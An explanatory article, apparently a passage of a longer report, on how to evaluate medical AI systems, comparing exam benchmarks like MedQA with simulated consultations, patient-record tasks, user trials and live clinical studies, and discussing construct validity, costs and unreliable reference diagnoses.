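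Medical students know which details matter, and a written case already contains most of them. How much a model helps also depends on the cases chosen, since it can't add much when students would recognise the disease anyway. Neither trial compared an older version of a system with a newer one that had a higher benchmark score. To find out whether a gain on MedQA helps users, an evaluator should randomise people between two such versions.

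### Simulated consultations and patient records

Simulations test whether a system can collect the facts itself, without the expense of recruiting people. For the man with painful urination, the system would start with only his complaint and have to ask about his sexual history and request the urine tests. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which good results on exam-style cases did not carry over to simulated conversations with patients.

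*EviDx* (2026) describes a setup of this kind, in which a model requests evidence from a simulated patient's record and looks up medical knowledge, while a second component keeps it from settling on a diagnosis too early. On 100 multiple-choice cases from the medical journal *JAMA*, the small model Qwen3-8B improved from 18% to 44% with this support, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 66%, with a margin of error of about nine points. The gains were less clear when the models had to name a diagnosis without options, which suggests that better access to evidence does not replace medical reasoning.

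Systems that work with patient records can also make mistakes that an exam can't reveal. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tests systems with a series of questions about a patient's discharge summaries, which hospitals write at the end of a stay. An answer gets no marks if it invents a diagnosis or attributes a finding from one hospital stay to another. The system must also name the notes and sections that support its answer. MedQA is a poor substitute for such a test, since its scores correlate at only 0.28 with performance on information-extraction tasks.

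A simulation can still differ from clinical practice in ways that change the result. Kucharski describes a 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, which led to headlines that the service underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. The researchers had asked for a single multiple-choice answer after one message. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the errors came from only two scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. When OpenAI reran the cases and let the model respond freely, the model asked for more information in over 80% of the cases that had caused concern.

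A group at Macquarie University also concluded that the reported error rate depended heavily on the format. But asking a question doesn't show that the model recognised an emergency, so a fair retest would continue each conversation to the end and check whether the model told the patient to go to hospital and how many messages that took.

### Evidence from live care

Only a few studies have examined language models in real consultations. Kucharski summarises one from primary care clinics in Kenya, where a model advised clinicians during almost 1,500 visits. The model's recommendations agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, and it corrected potentially risky decisions by clinicians in around 8% of visits.

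The clinicians' behaviour reduced the benefit. They ignored just over 60% of the model's suggestions for changing their notes. When they acted on its advice, they were more likely to adopt a harmful recommendation than a beneficial one. This probably compares the adoption rate for each kind of advice, not the total number adopted, because harmful recommendations seem to have been rare. Even so, a benchmark that scored only the model's recommendations would not have detected this problem.

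A system can also agree with guidelines without improving patients' health. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, sees insufficient evidence that any of these systems will improve patient outcomes. Rodman thinks better outcomes are too much to expect of a reference tool, because nobody demands that a textbook reduce deaths. The right standard depends on what the developer claims. A tool for looking up doses needs to provide correct doses quickly, while a developer who says that a system saves lives needs evidence from patient outcomes.

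### Does the benchmark measure what it claims to?

*Construct validity* is evidence that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, such as diagnosing patients or giving safe advice. That ability is called the construct. Zhao and colleagues argue that the meaning of a score depends on the construct, the tasks that stand in for it and how the answers are scored. When a benchmark leaves these unclear, its scores can't count as evidence of clinical usefulness.

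By this standard, the case for MedQA is mixed. Its questions cover knowledge that doctors need, and its scores predict results on diagnosis and treatment tasks reasonably well. But a mathematics test predicts clinical results almost as well, and MedQA scores are poor predictors of how well a system extracts information or manages a patient's care. MedQA is therefore better described as a measure of medical exam ability than of clinical skill.

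Defenders of exams can accept all this and still use exams as the inexpensive first screen that Yang and colleagues suggest, because a screen only requires that low scores usually indicate poor performance.

The screening argument does not justify using exam scores to rank the systems that pass. If two systems score 94% and 95%, both have passed the screen, and the choice between them should depend on tests closer to their intended use.

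In 2025, OpenEvidence announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam. Kucharski asks whether people would have seen a bad score as a weakness in the system or dismissed the exam as unrepresentative. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by writing down, before the test, the claim and the result that would count against it. For example, a study can refute the claim that "doctors in our emergency department will find the right dose more often with system A than with system B", but "system A is better at medicine" is too vague to test.

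### Choosing an evaluation

More realistic evaluations usually cost more and detect only larger differences. The figures below are rough and come from studies of the sizes described in this and earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Main cost | Realism | Reference standard | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | about $60 for twelve models on 3,076 questions | low: all facts and options supplied | answer key | 1 to 2 points on MedQA |
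| Free-text answers with a rubric | doctors' time to write criteria and check the judge | moderate: no options | doctors' criteria | about 4 points between two averages on 525 tasks |
| Blind ratings of real queries | about 40 hours of doctors' time for 1,156 comparisons | real questions, but no patient present | raters' judgement | about 6 points either way for wins minus losses |
| Simulated consultations or record tasks | building the simulation and many model calls | the system must find the facts | known diagnosis or record | about 9 points either way with 100 cases |
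| Experiment with users | recruiting over a thousand people | real users, invented cases | doctors' agreed answers | about 6 points between groups of 600 responses |
| Live care | clinic time, safeguards and follow-up | highest | guidelines, expert review or outcomes | thousands of patients for rare harms |

Few studies measure patient outcomes because serious harms are rare, so detecting a change in their rate takes many patients. Suppose 2% of patients suffer a serious complication and a better system would reduce this to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial that randomised whole clinics would need more, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results.

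An evaluator can save money by using these methods in order. An exam and a rubric can reduce ten candidates to three, and blind ratings of answers to the hospital's own queries can reduce three to two. A trial with the intended users can then compare the last two systems, or the better one with current practice. The queries should come from the department that will use the system, because the two studies of OpenEvidence disagree too much for an evaluator to predict from them which system would do best there.

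### Outcomes and final diagnoses can mislead too

Testing a system on patient records does not remove the problem of a faulty answer key, because recorded diagnoses can also be wrong. Many patients recover or go home before a test confirms the diagnosis, and the doctor records the most likely explanation. If 10% of recorded diagnoses are wrong, a system that always gives the correct diagnosis would score about 90%.

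The recorded diagnosis may also match the system's suggestion because the doctor saw that suggestion first and trusted it. Evaluators can avoid this by having specialists decide on the diagnosis later, using test results and follow-up visits, without seeing the system's answer. They should also include patients who never had a definitive test, since those who did are usually sicker or harder to diagnose.

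Whether a patient recovered is often easier to establish than the diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence of whether the advice was right. Many infections clear up despite the wrong treatment, and some patients who are treated correctly still die. If the man with painful urination feels better after a week, he may still have chlamydia and pass it on. Random assignment makes such luck roughly equal in both groups, so a trial with enough patients can show whether a system helped on average. It usually can't show which of the system's answers were correct, so clinicians still have to review individual cases.
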